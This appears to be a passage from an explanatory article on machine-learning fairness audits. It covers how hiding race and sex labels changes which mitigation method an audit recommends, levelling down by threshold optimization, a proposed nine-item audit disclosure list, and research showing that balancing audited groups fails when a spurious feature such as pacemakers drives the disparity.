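| Labels kept | Recommendation changed, labels hidden at random | Recommendation changed, labels hidden unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | – |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
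| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| 0% | 60.2% | – |

A rerun changes the sample of people as well as the randomness in training, whereas the audits with hidden labels use the same people as the fully labelled audit. So although hiding some labels mattered less in the study than repeating the whole audit, it might still matter more than the randomness in training alone. Many of the changes were between methods that performed almost equally. Only 18.1% of comparisons had a change in which each audit's chosen method led by at least one percentage point in that audit.

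With no labels at all, the rate is 60.2%, which is above the rate for reruns, but most of the excess comes from how the audit handles ties. Reweighing then gives every example the same weight and protected-group mixing has no groups to mix, so both produce the same model as ERM. The audit breaks such ties alphabetically, and the study counts the new name as a new recommendation. When Tomar counted identical models as one method, the rate fell to 43.7%, below the rate for reruns.

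The most important limitation is that Tomar hid the labels only from the methods. The audits still used everyone's true race and sex to measure disparities and choose a method, so the study doesn't show that an audit can do without labels. A real auditor with missing labels would have to estimate the disparities, and the possible values could cover a wide range.

### Equality by making everyone worse off

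Threshold optimization reduced the gap in error rates between race-by-sex groups by 8.7 points on average, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. Reducing a disparity by making better-off groups worse off, without helping the others, is called levelling down.

Changing a group's cut-off trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, but can't make the model better at telling positive cases from negative ones in that group. If the model does this badly for one group, the only way to give all groups the same error rates is to make the predictions for the others equally bad.

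Part of the measured loss comes from the choice of metric, because threshold optimization is designed to achieve high balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. Its balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

An audit that checks race and sex separately could miss a loss of accuracy in a group defined by both. In 94.2% of the cases where threshold optimization narrowed a race or sex gap by at least a point, it also did noticeable harm by some race-by-sex measure, usually by lowering the accuracy of the worst group. However, two ordinary models that differ only in their random seeds show the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Only 1.7% of the threshold-optimization cases were accurate enough to be considered under the audit's main criterion, and among these the rate was 61.7%, which is not clearly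 different from 55.0%.

The worst group also varied between models. The worst race-by-sex group differed between two ordinary models with different seeds 58.4% of the time, and between threshold optimization and ERM 73.4% of the time. Tomar had already excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which left an average of 12 of the 18 possible race-by-sex groups.

Tomar proposes that every audit report disclose nine things:

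| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Selection rule | The criterion, the accuracy requirement and how the audit breaks ties |
| 3. Equivalent methods | Which methods give identical predictions with the labels available |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes between fully labelled runs with different seeds |
| 5. Availability | The share of labels available and the number of unknown records |
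| 6. Reason for gaps | Whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups |
| 7. Combined groups | Disparities between combinations of attributes, next to those for each attribute alone |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy of any group, next to the overall accuracy |
| 9. Worst group | Which group it is, and how often this changes between runs |

Local Law 144 already requires something like fields 5, 7 and 8. Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers fields 3, 4 and 9. An auditor with only partial labels can't produce field 4 exactly as described, because it requires a fully labelled run. Tomar hasn't yet tested the list on the regulators and buyers it is meant for.

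### Which groups should training use?

A developer who finds a disparity between two groups might retrain the model with those groups balanced, but this can fail if something else causes the disparity. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other. Balancing the sexes in training didn't help. Later research found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as signs of disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. When the test data was balanced for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

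Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the model detects fluid around the lungs, the spurious feature is a pacemaker, and the audit compares men with women. The pacemaker feature matches the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in training, but for 50% of each in the test set.

Balancing the sexes can't remove the spurious association between pacemaker and diagnosis, because the two still match in 80% to 95% of the weighted training data, whatever weight each sex gets. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers this to 50%.

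The next table gives results for the audited groups, such as men and women, averaged over the four datasets and two methods, Group DRO and group-balanced resampling.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse audited group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Audited groups | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Audited group and class | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious feature and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
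| Audited group, spurious feature and class | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Training with the audited groups was no better than training with random ones. It did slightly worse than ERM in the table, but within the variation between runs. Across the four training methods tested, using the audited groups lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the spurious feature has a much clearer advantage, at least for accuracy. The average gap depends heavily on one dataset of coloured digits, where ERM's gap was 19.4 points, compared with 5.2 or less on the others.

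Alloula and colleagues don't suggest changing the groups used in the audit. An auditor concerned about differences between men and women should still compare them, even if the developer trains with groups based on pacemakers.

However, the developer has to know about the pacemakers. The researchers created the spurious association themselves in these experiments, but in practice the relevant feature may be unrecorded. Alloula and colleagues recommend looking for the cause of the errors first, and not using these methods if there is no reason to think the recorded attributes are related to it. Balancing the wrong groups is also risky because protecting known groups can harm one that the developer has overlooked.

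Other imperfections in the groups affected the methods less. When the groups were based on the spurious feature and class, mislabelling up to 10% of the examples did little harm. Splitting groups more finely than necessary also made no significant difference, so a developer who suspects that several attributes are spurious could use all of them to define the groups.
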